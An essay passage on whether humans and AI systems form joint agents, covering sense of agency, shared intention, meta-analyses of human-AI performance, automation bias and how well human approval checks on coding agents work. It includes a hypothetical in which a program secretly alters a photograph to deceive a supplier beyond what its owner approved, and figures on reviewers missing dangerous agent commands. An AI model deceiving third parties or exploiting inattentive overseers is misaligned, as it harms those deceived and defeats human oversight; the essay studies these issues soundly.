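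On this view the user and her arm are two agents, each of which models the other. Otto and his notebook formed a single agent because the notebook had no aims that could conflict with his. The more agency an arm has in Pilarski and colleagues' sense, the less it resembles the notebook, even if the user feels that it belongs to her body.

### Feeling in control

One possible way to decide whose intention a movement carries out is to ask the user whether they felt in control of it. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions, and through them events in the world, the sense of agency. The leading explanation, the comparator model, is that people compare the result they expected with the result they perceive, and feel less in control when the two differ. Researchers measure the feeling with questionnaires or through intentional binding, people's tendency to judge the delay between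 an action and its effect as shorter when they caused the effect.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) asked 24 people to guide a robot arm to objects with a joystick while a program supplied between none and all of the direction. Even when the program supplied all of it, the arm moved only while the participant pushed the joystick, so participants decided whether and how fast it moved but not where. As the program's share increased, the arm took shorter paths, and participants agreed less with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". This trade-off was not strict, since in some trials where the program's share was high, the arm took a nearly optimal path and the participant's agency score was still above neutral.

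When participants could set α with a dial, α averaged close to 0.5 in more than half of the trials. This is weak evidence of what they preferred, because the dial started at 0.5 and participants didn't change it during the task in two thirds of the trials.

Other experiments on automation have had mixed results, as Collier and colleagues acknowledge. Bruno Berberian and colleagues found in 2012 that people supervising a simulated aircraft felt less in control as the autopilot did more. Kazuya Inoue, Yuji Takeda and Motohiro Kimura found in 2017 that people credited themselves with improvements that came from a computer's help, even when they knew it was helping. The comparator model can explain both results. Help weakens the user's sense of agency when it makes a movement differ from what she expects, but can strengthen it when it brings the movement closer to her goal.

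Brain interfaces show the second effect clearly, because the user has no moving hand to compare with what she sees. In 2015, Nathan Evans and colleagues had participants control movement on a screen by imagining movements, and sometimes altered the display. Participants generally felt less in control when the display departed from the decoded signal. But when the alteration corrected a poorly controlled movement, they could feel more in control the further the display departed from that signal.

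Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's users had a similar experience. In the aggressive mode they followed the robot's motion with their own arms without realising they were not in control, and thought the motion matched their own very well. Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley produced the illusion deliberately in 1999. A participant and a confederate moved a cursor together over a picture of many small objects. Sometimes the confederate forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. Participants were more inclined to say they had intended the stop if they heard the word "swan" a few seconds before it than if they heard it half a minute before or just afterwards.

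A user's sense of agency is therefore poor evidence of what caused the movement. The copilot that brings coffee every morning would leave her feeling in control on nine mornings in ten, even though her signal never changes what it does. Her sense of agency is better evidence that her goal was achieved, whoever worked out the route, if she sees the whole result and it matches what she wanted. It is least reliable when she doesn't see the agent's steps, because she then has nothing to compare with her expectations.

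### Plans that two parties share

So far we have assumed that the intention belongs to the user and that the machine carries it out well or badly. Philosophers of action have also asked how two parties can share an intention.

Michael Bratman observes that plans are usually partial. Someone who decides to visit a friend on Saturday leaves the train and the gift for later. On this view, it isn't odd for a machine to fill in details, since every plan needs someone to do so. For two people to share an intention to paint a house, Bratman requires each to intend that they paint it together through plans that mesh, meaning plans that can both succeed. Their plans don't mesh if one intends to paint the house all red and the other all blue. Neither has to care about every detail, so one may leave the choice of brushes entirely to the other. All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that each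 knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

The misread invoice fails the meshing condition. The owner meant to settle the matter by talking to the supplier and the program meant to settle it by paying, and these plans couldn't both be carried out. In the email case, their plans mesh as long as nothing in the program's 747 bits conflicts with a plan she already has. She might not care how the email opens, but a threat of legal action would conflict with her plan to keep the supplier.

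An unreliable interface prevents the pair from meeting the condition of common knowledge. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved that if messages can get lost, no number of confirmations produces common knowledge of their content. The owner's "yes" may get lost, and so may the program's receipt and every further confirmation. People who arrange to meet by text message have the same problem and still act together, so a weaker condition, such as well-founded mutual confidence, is probably enough. A greater difficulty, raised in *Acting with AI*, is that current systems may have no intentions for the owner's plan to mesh with. If they have none, her plan can still fit the program's behaviour, but the pair does not share an intention in Bratman's sense.

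Margaret Gilbert instead holds that acting together requires a joint commitment, which the parties make by expressing readiness to each other and which neither can cancel alone. In her best-known example, two people are walking together. If one strides ahead, the other may rebuke him, and neither may leave without the other's agreement. A narrow interface does not prevent such a commitment, since a nod or a tap can express readiness. But the owner can switch off her program at any time without its permission, and it has no standing to complain. Critics of Gilbert doubt that every shared activity creates such obligations, and Bratman's account does without them. If Gilbert is right, though, a person who may switch off her machine at will has not made a joint commitment with it, however well they work together.

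### Three voters and two

Christian List and Philip Pettit focus more on how the whole group is organised than on how its members regard one another. They consider a group an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both in a reasonably consistent way. Their main argument that such a group is something beyond its members is based on the discursive dilemma.

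Suppose three partners in a firm must decide whether to dispute an invoice. They agree to dispute it only if the goods arrived late and the contract allows a deduction for lateness.

| | Were the goods late? | Does the contract allow a deduction? | Dispute the invoice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each partner is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for disputing the invoice and a majority also votes against disputing it. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can accept every consistent combination of opinions, treat all members equally, treat all questions alike and always give a complete and consistent answer. A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give up at least one of the other conditions. It might vote only on the reasons and accept what follows. The firm then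 disputes the invoice, although two of its three partners think it shouldn't. It has a judgement of its own, in the sense that the judgement can't be inferred from what most partners think about the same question.

The dilemma doesn't carry over directly to a pair. A majority of two requires both members to agree. If each member is consistent, the opinions they share are consistent too, because each member holds all of them. A pair of equals can therefore deadlock, but it can't contradict itself in this way. If Ana and Ben were the only partners, they would agree that the goods were late and on nothing else. Giving one of them the casting vote removes the deadlock, but the result is then that partner's opinion. In most human-AI pairs, the person holds the casting vote.

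Something like the dilemma returns if the members divide the questions between them. Suppose the program has Ben's opinions and decides matters of fact, while the owner has Carla's and decides what the contract means. The program decides that the goods were late, and the owner decides that the contract allows a deduction. The program acts on both decisions, so the pair disputes the invoice, although each member alone would have accepted it. Franz Dietrich and List analysed such conflicts in 2008.

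This is about the best case for saying that a pair has a judgement of its own, but it depends on the owner letting the procedure run. If she sees a final screen that reads "Dispute this invoice?", she will say no, and the pair's decision will again be hers. An approval button tends to keep the pair from having a judgement of its own, provided she considers the question herself instead of trusting the program's conclusion.

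### Arguments over mixed groups

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that people and machines can form genuine collective agents. It proposes judging a group by three functional criteria rather than by the inner lives of its members. The members' goals must be aligned, their abilities must complement each other so that together they can do what neither could alone, and their interaction must remain stable despite errors and surprises. A doctor who understands a patient's circumstances and a program that finds patterns in thousands of scans might satisfy all three.

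These criteria may let in too much. A carpenter and her saw complement each other and interact stably, and the saw has no goals that could conflict with hers. The paper replies that some contributions are constitutive of the collective's thinking while others are merely instrumental. But that distinction is itself in dispute, as it was for Adams and Aizawa, so the reply needs an independent way to draw it. The paper also considers the objection that AI lacks practical reason, which would make it the subject's tool. It answers that collective agency requires stable integration, not shared experience. This is plausible, since a company has no experiences either. But a company has members who can understand its aims and notice when it departs from them, and in a human-AI pair only the human clearly can.

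In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, the philosopher David Storrs-Fox defends the idea that larger organisations can be mixed group agents. He imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents work as engineers, managers and inspectors alongside people, and argues that the mixed group may be the only group agent there. Someone could object that the human employees form a group agent and the AI systems are its equipment. Storrs-Fox replies that the human employees may not form a group by themselves, any more than a university's left-handed members do, because they coordinate only through the whole organisation.

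Storrs-Fox's reply works much less well for a pair. Without the machine, the person in a human-AI pair still has goals and acts on them, so we can find an agent without positing a mixed one. Storrs-Fox also holds that a mixed group is culpable for an action only if it could apply a grasp of moral matters to that action, which requires people to play an appropriate part in producing it. In a pair, one person has to supply all of that grasp, through whatever the interface shows her.

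### A step the user did not see

Suppose the program displays "Request a €500 refund from this supplier?" and the owner taps yes. The program then sends the supplier a photograph it altered to make the goods look damaged, and the refund arrives. Did anyone intend to deceive the supplier?

Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a formal definition of intention in 2018. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something by an action if some other action would have been at least as good had the agent been unable to affect that thing. The comparison uses the agent's own beliefs and values. To intend a particular result, the agent must also think that result possible.

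Suppose the program values a refund at 500 and estimates that the altered photograph succeeds 90 per cent of the time and an honest request 50 per cent. The expected values are 450 and 250, so it alters the photograph. If the supplier would falsely believe that the goods were damaged whatever the program did, an honest request would also succeed 90 per cent of the time. Altering the photograph would no longer be better, so by this definition the program intended to deceive. Suppose the supplier also disciplines the clerk who packed the goods. If we hold that punishment fixed instead, altering the photograph still has the higher expected value, 450 against 250, so the program caused that harm without intending it.

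The owner could approve or refuse. If she expected an honest request, approving was worth 250 to her and refusing was worth nothing. If her choice had made no difference to whether the refund arrived, refusing would have been just as good, so she intended to get the refund. She gave the altered photograph no probability, so she did not intend the deception. This would be true even if she had stopped reading proposals months ago, because the definition concerns what she was aiming at, not how careful she was. It does not settle whether she is to blame for not asking.

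Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2024) build on this definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They say an agent intended an outcome if some alternative would have been just as good had that outcome been guaranteed. The guarantee may cover only some circumstances, so an agent can intend an outcome in one situation and cause it as a side effect in another. In the refund case, the two definitions agree about the owner and about the program. Ward and colleagues also connect intention to behaviour, which matters when nobody can read a program's values directly. An engineer could simulate a supplier who already believes that the goods arrived damaged. If the program then stops altering photographs, it had been altering them to produce that belief. If it continues, it had some other reason or had learned a habit. People who deny that programs have intentions can accept the test as a description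 of how the program selects its actions.

Applying either definition to the pair as a single agent requires deciding what the pair believes, which can be done in more than one way. If the pair knows whatever either member knows, as it would if they communicated freely, it knew about the photograph and intended the deception. If it knows only what crossed the interface, it intended an ordinary refund. The two accounts would have agreed if the owner's screen had included the phrase "using an altered photograph". If she had still said yes because she expected the trick to work, she would have intended the deception herself.

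## Do human-AI pairs do better than their members, and do human checks work?

If the owner's screen had shown that her program was about to send an altered photograph, she could have stopped it. Designers add approval buttons because they expect a person to improve on what the machine would do alone. Some engineers also treat such an improvement as a sign that the person and machine form a single agent.

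### Outperformance as a criterion

Rockbach, Fuchs and Bennewitz (2025), in *An Approach to Joint Hybrid Decision Making between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, regard a person and an AI system as a "joint agent" if they are more competent together than either is alone. They define competence as

c = r × P(g|S),

where P(g|S) is the average probability of reaching a goal across the situations S that may arise. The factor r measures economy. It is 1 if the agent spends no resources and 0 if it spends an unacceptable amount.

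Suppose the invoice program alone does the right task 98 times in 100 at almost no cost, so that c is 0.98. When the owner checks its proposals, the pair gets 99.5 per cent right, but her time lowers r to 0.9 and c to about 0.90. By this criterion, they aren't a joint agent. If her time cost nothing, they would be one, even though they worked together in exactly the same way. Rockbach and colleagues accept that an outside observer has to choose the goal and the situations. They also say competence is practically impossible to estimate for complex problems, because the observer would have to watch the agent repeatedly in a large share of the possible situations.

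The criterion also admits pairs that are plainly two agents. Rockbach and colleagues say in a footnote that the simplest way to combine a human and an AI system is to let them act in parallel without interacting. If the owner handles domestic invoices and the program handles foreign ones, they may clear more invoices by Friday than either could alone. By the criterion, they would then be a joint agent with an interface of zero bandwidth. Outperformance shows whether a combination is worth having, not whether it has one set of goals, can pass a safety assessment as a unit, or can bear blame. Still, the usual argument for giving the person a say depends on her improving the result, and there is now a lot of evidence on whether she does.

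### Centaur chess

Chess has the longest record of human-AI pairs. In 1998, Kasparov and Topalov played a six-game match in León with the help of computers. Each had an hour per game and a chess program, and in two of the games they also had a database of past games. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, and he concluded that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculation.

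In 2005, the Playchess server held a "freestyle" tournament, where entrants could use any mix of people and computers. Grandmasters with strong machines took part, but two American amateurs running three computers won. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good method of working with machines could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a worse method. In the same year, the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel won two games and drew a third against Hydra, then the most powerful chess supercomputer, in a match lasting many months.

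The human advantage didn't last. In a large freestyle event in 2017, a computer engine finished first and the best centaur came third.

Correspondence chess should give humans the best chance to contribute, because players have days to think about a move and may use any engine. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd, which ended in 2022, with only two more, and he reports in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that one of his wins came from a clerical error. Edwards used to find moves that engines missed. In a 2017 game, he had prepared a strong bishop move that they had underrated because it seemed at first to lose a piece. Now that engines use neural networks, he thinks the main hope left to humans may be slow manoeuvring within a fixed pawn structure. He tried this in the final and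 spent 37 moves inducing his opponent to advance one pawn a single square. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He changed his plan, and the game was still drawn.

*World Correspondence Chess Championship* lists ten joint champions for the 33rd final, which ended in 2025. In a November 2023 forum post, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) counted 55 draws by then and found this unsurprising because the 17 players were all using versions of the same engine. Chess960 shuffles the pieces at the start to make prepared openings useless, but this has not reliably produced a single winner either. The ninth correspondence Chess960 World Cup has eight winners.

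These draws suggest that whatever people add now rarely changes the result, but they don't prove that people add nothing. If both sides have the same engine and good play leads to a draw, a player can't win even if her judgement is slightly better than the engine's. To measure her contribution, the organisers would have to enter the engine by itself, with the same computer and time.

By the outperformance criterion, the amateurs and their computers were probably a joint agent in 2005, but a correspondence champion and his engine may not be one today. Today's players work with their engines at least as closely as the amateurs did. The main difference is that engines are now much stronger on their own.

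### What the meta-analyses found

*Human-AI Collaboration* begins with the claim that humans and AI systems perform better together than alone. Whether this is true depends on which member the pair is compared with. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish augmentation, where the pair outperforms the person alone, from synergy, where it outperforms both the person alone and the machine alone. They combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the machine alone and the pair.

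Each result is given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Compared with people working alone, the pairs had a g of 0.64, which means that the average pair did better than about 74 per cent of those people if scores follow a bell curve. Compared with the better of their two members, the pairs had a g of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average the experimenters would have got better results by using only that member.

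The effect differed by type of task. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, g was −0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it was 0.19. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not, since only 34 effect sizes came from such tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying an idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. An owner who approves or refuses a finished proposal is in much the same position.

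The relative strength of the members mattered even more. The pair did better than either member alone when the person was the stronger one (g = 0.46), but did worse than the machine alone when the machine was stronger (g = −0.54).

It is uncertain how far this applies to current AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments predate the most advanced language models and mostly tested systems that sort cases into categories. The experiments' results varied enormously, so the average is a poor predictor of how any particular pair will perform. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

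Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, this time using AI agents to find the studies, judge whether they qualified and extract the numbers.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Effect sizes comparing the pair with the person alone | 370 | 1,955 |
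| Effect sizes comparing it with the better member | 370 | 171 |
| Pair against person alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Pair against better member | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

The pattern is the same, although the two sets of studies hardly overlap. The loss is smaller, at −0.20, without the eight experiments that differed most from the rest. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that researchers published small studies less often when the results were disappointing. There may also be extraction errors, since people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, fewer than one in ten, show whether the machine would have done better without the person.

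In the 2026 data, pairs did better when the person and the machine handled different parts of a task, whether compared with the person alone or with the better member. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for further experiments, because studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways. A Swedish trial of breast screening, with more than 100,000 women, divided the work in this way. For half of the women, an AI system sorted the scans by risk, so that two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read each of the others. Compared with the usual double reading, this procedure found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. The trial showed augmentation but could not test for synergy, because it had no group in which the system worked alone.

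### Doctors, forecasters and programmers

In two trials, doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did no better than GPT-4 alone. In the first, published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, barely above the 74 per cent for those with only their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with the usual sources. In the second trial, published in 2025, the same group asked 92 doctors how to manage patients' care after a diagnosis. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by about 6.5 points, to roughly the level of GPT-4 alone.

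Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people forecasting questions. Those who could consult a GPT-4 assistant were roughly a quarter more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The gain appeared even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. Users may have benefited from arguing with the assistant or thinking longer, as well as from its forecasts.

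For programmers, the question is usually whether AI makes them faster. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in 2025 in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. When METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools, it found signs of a speed-up, but considered the estimate unreliable because many developers had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

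All these trials used models that are now old. A stronger model scores higher alone and can also give people more help, so both sides of the comparison change.

### When a second judgement helps

Suppose a program is right with probability a, and a person reviews everything it proposes. She corrects a share h of its wrong proposals and spoils a share f of its right ones. The pair is then right with probability

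a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h.

This exceeds a only if (1 − a)h is greater than af, or

h/f > a/(1 − a).

If the program is right 73 per cent of the time, an owner who reviews its proposals has to be about 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong one as to spoil a right one to match the accuracy of the program alone. If the program is right 98 per cent of the time, she has to be 49 times as likely. At that level, if she wrongly changes one good proposal in a hundred, she has to correct about half of the bad ones to break even. As the program improves, she has to become much more discriminating, even though she sees fewer mistakes to learn from.

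The members' errors must also differ. If the owner misreads exactly those contracts that the program misreads, h is zero. But different errors aren't sufficient, as two experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis show. In both, participants saw a case and an AI prediction through the same kind of interface. When they classified pictures of birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. When they tried to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone only 55 per cent and the pair 69 per cent.

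If the members' errors were independent, at least one member would be right about 95 per cent of the birds and 88 per cent of the reviews. The bird-watchers came fairly close to that limit, reaching 90 per cent, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes. The review readers overruled the AI wrongly more often than rightly, and would have done better to accept every prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than a machine at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. That seems plausible, because someone who picks between two options and is right 55 per cent of the time is often right by luck, and lucky guesses don't help her judge when to disagree with the machine.

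*Human-AI Collaboration* limits its recommendations to experts who can assess what the AI produces, which is close to the condition for a gain. Even experts can trust AI too much or too little. In *Can AI Make the Team?*, in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni says that AI has had too much influence on criminal sentencing, but that he has seen doctors discount its decisions too much. In the formula, accepting the AI's decisions too readily lowers h, and discounting them too readily raises f.

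### Too little information

A reviewer may miss a mistake because she lacks the information to recognise it, the time to act or the attention to notice. A wider interface directly helps only with a lack of information, and even there the evidence is mixed.

In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer had no significant effect on the pair's performance. In the 2026 data, explanations are associated with larger gains over people alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link with synergy. One possible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Such an explanation sends more bits to the person without helping her tell good proposals from bad ones.

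People also follow a machine when they already have the information to contradict it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of these ratings were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggested rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
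| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

All the radiologists could see the whole image. Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, but it more than doubled the chance of rejecting a wrong one. Even the very experienced radiologists were still quite susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had found something similar in 1999 with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while others monitored the instruments on their own. Students with the computer noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to mention, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events. Those with the computer also followed its recommendations about 65 per cent of the time when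 the instruments contradicted them, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right.

### Too little time

The best measurements of how long people need to step in come from automated driving. The car asks the driver to take over, and researchers time how long the driver takes to do so. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies, most of them in simulators, and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. A car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers about 90 metres in that time. Drivers were slower when they had been holding a phone or a similar device, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had practised a takeover.

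Average response times don't show how long the slowest drivers take. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) told 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control in the absence of an emergency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The longest times would probably be shorter in an emergency, but a system that always allowed eight seconds would still give some drivers too little time.

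People who respond faster may respond less well. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings of five and seven seconds. With the shorter warning, drivers reacted sooner, but they braked more and checked the surrounding traffic less. A driver can therefore have a hand on the wheel without having understood the situation. Similarly, an owner whose program makes a payment unless she vetoes it within five seconds may manage to tap in time, but she can't read the supplier's history first, however much bandwidth she has.

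### Too little attention

People can overlook mistakes even when they have plenty of time and all the information they need, partly because mistakes are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. People who review an accurate program's proposals are in the second situation, because nearly every proposal they see is fine.

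The best figures for software agents come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. In manual mode, it asks users for permission before running many commands, and they approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

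Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. During each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Early in a session, testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they refused about 5 per cent.

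A lack of information probably doesn't explain the result, since the command was on the screen and the request asked for a decision about it. Some testers may not have understood the command, but inattention better explains why the rate fell so far during a session. The figures should be read with caution, though, because Anthropic published them to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

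In the inequality for a gain, we can set h to 13.6 per cent and f to 3 per cent, using the share of requests that ordinary users reject as a rough estimate of needless refusals. The ratio of h to f is then about 4.5, so such a reviewer would make the pair more accurate only if more than 18 per cent of the agent's commands were wrong. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but refusing a harmless command may waste a minute, while approving a dangerous one may destroy a week's work. If a missed danger does a thousand times as much harm as a needless refusal, this reviewer prevents more harm than it causes even when only one command in 4,000 is dangerous, although it does not make the pair more accurate.

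People seem to pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Plans are less frequent than commands and contain more information about what the agent intends to do, so users may examine them more closely. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another one, so this figure doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous plan more often than a dangerous command.

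Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Experienced users appear to replace approval with supervision. According to an earlier Anthropic study, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, they do so in more than 40 per cent. Over the same span, the share of work steps that users interrupt rises from about 5 per cent to 9 per cent. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

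Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, the reason given in 32 per cent of cases. In 17 per cent, the reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions show that users notice some problems, but not how many they miss. Users also have to be present to interrupt. Half of Claude Code's work steps last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1 per cent lasted more than 45 minutes. A user who leaves during such a step can inspect the result later, but by then the agent may have deleted files she would have told it to keep.

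## Should safety be assessed for the pair or for each member?

If a coding agent deletes files while its user is away, an assessor could look for the fault in the agent, in the user, or in the arrangement that let the agent work alone. Traditional safety engineering divides a system into components, estimates how often each one fails, and combines the estimates. If this works for a human-AI pair, an assessor can test the program and the person separately and calculate the pair's risk from the results. Otherwise, the assessor has to study them together, and might even be able to treat them as one agent in the safety-unit sense, without assessing each one separately.

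### Accidents without a broken part

According to Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the traditional method of analyzing each component separately works only if the components operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the whole. There must also be no feedback loops, and an analyst must be able to examine the interactions between two components at a time.

People often break the second condition. A flight simulator at the University of Graz has the same rudder pedals as the real aircraft, but the simulator's pedals keep breaking. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, and the simulator's software left this out. Without that cue, pilots didn't realize they had stopped, so they braked longer and harder than they needed to. An assessor who looked at the parts might blame weak pedals or rough pilots.

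The same kind of mismatch contributed to a fatal accident on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and two of the 70 people on board died. Thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, are dangerous in the air, so the software kept them locked until the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed. It also locked the spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, until either both shock absorbers were compressed or the wheels on both sides were turning fast enough. The crew could not override either lock.

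Air traffic control had warned the crew of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the pilot followed the flight manual and approached faster than usual. The right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The left gear did not register the landing until nine seconds and 755 metres later, and the spoilers and reversers began to work only then. The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

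The aircraft had 2,030 metres left at first contact. At the average deceleration of the actual landing, about 2.1 metres per second squared, it would have needed some 1,800 metres to stop from its speed at that moment. This rough calculation somewhat underestimates the stopping distance, because tyres grip poorly while the wings still carry much of the weight, but it suggests how much the nine seconds mattered.

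The software met its specification, and the pilot chose his speed according to his instructions. The crew believed they had landed, but the interface gave them no way to tell the computer. A button could have conveyed this in one bit. But the crew's belief was premature, since only one side of the aircraft had properly touched down. A button that worked whenever a crew believed they had landed would bring back the danger the lock was meant to prevent.

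The accident is an imperfect example because the investigators also criticised the crew. The tailwind exceeded the aircraft's limit, and the crew should have abandoned the landing. Worn tyres and water on the runway made things worse. The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander is a clearer example, though it involved no person. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) describes how the legs deployed as planned and shook the footpad sensors within their design limits. The sensors sent a brief signal, as required, and the computer shut down the descent engines, as specified. The lander fell to the surface and broke up.

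Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, concludes that safety is a problem of control and not only of failure. A controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the current situation and updates it from feedback. In Warsaw, the pilots believed the aircraft was on the ground, but the computer's model had it in the air. In Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an analyst examines each command a controller can give and asks whether harm could follow if the command is missing, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time, stopped too soon or continued too long.

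Applying this to the owner's "yes" would probably reveal the danger in the word "settle", which separate tests of her thumb and the payment software would have missed.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. But they are promoting their own method, and Leveson wrote in 2026 that scientific evaluations and comparisons of the new tools were only beginning. The accidents themselves are better evidence because they show that sound components can make a dangerous system, though not that an assessor can ignore the components. An assessor using STPA studies the pair as a whole but must also model what each controller believes and how it decides, so the assessor isn't treating the pair as one agent in the safety-unit sense.

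### How automation changes the person

A reviewer's reliability also depends on which tasks are left to her after automation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the rest, including emergencies. But operators who seldom control a plant lose the skill to control it. A former expert who takes over may overcorrect and be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own action. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

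Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Testing the invoice program's owner in her first week therefore reveals little about how she will review its proposals after a year.

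People also prevent accidents in ways that nobody planned. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper, calls human variability an indispensable asset, without which few common safety solutions would work. If the owner phones a supplier because a proposal seems odd, she departs from the procedure but may save the firm €50,000. An assessment that counted every departure as an error would penalize her for the call.

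Erik Hollnagel and David Woods took the combination of person and machine as their basic unit of study and called it a joint cognitive system. Baxter explains in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* that they wanted to know what the two achieve together and why, instead of treating them as separate things that interact. This is a good way to find problems like the one in Warsaw. But any person using an artefact counts as a joint cognitive system, so an assessor can't use the label to decide which pairs are safe to treat as a unit. The system's boundary also depends partly on the purpose of the analysis. For example, someone studying what the invoice program does overnight, while its owner sleeps, may have good reason to leave the owner out.

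### Combining the error rates

Suppose 2 per cent of an agent's actions are harmful, and a reviewer who checks every action catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones. The share that gets through is

0.02 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent.

If the harmful actions look plausible and she catches only 30 per cent of them, 1.4 per cent get through, which is seven times as many. These figures are illustrative, but an assessor can't measure a reviewer's catch rate once and use it for every agent, because the rate depends on what kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

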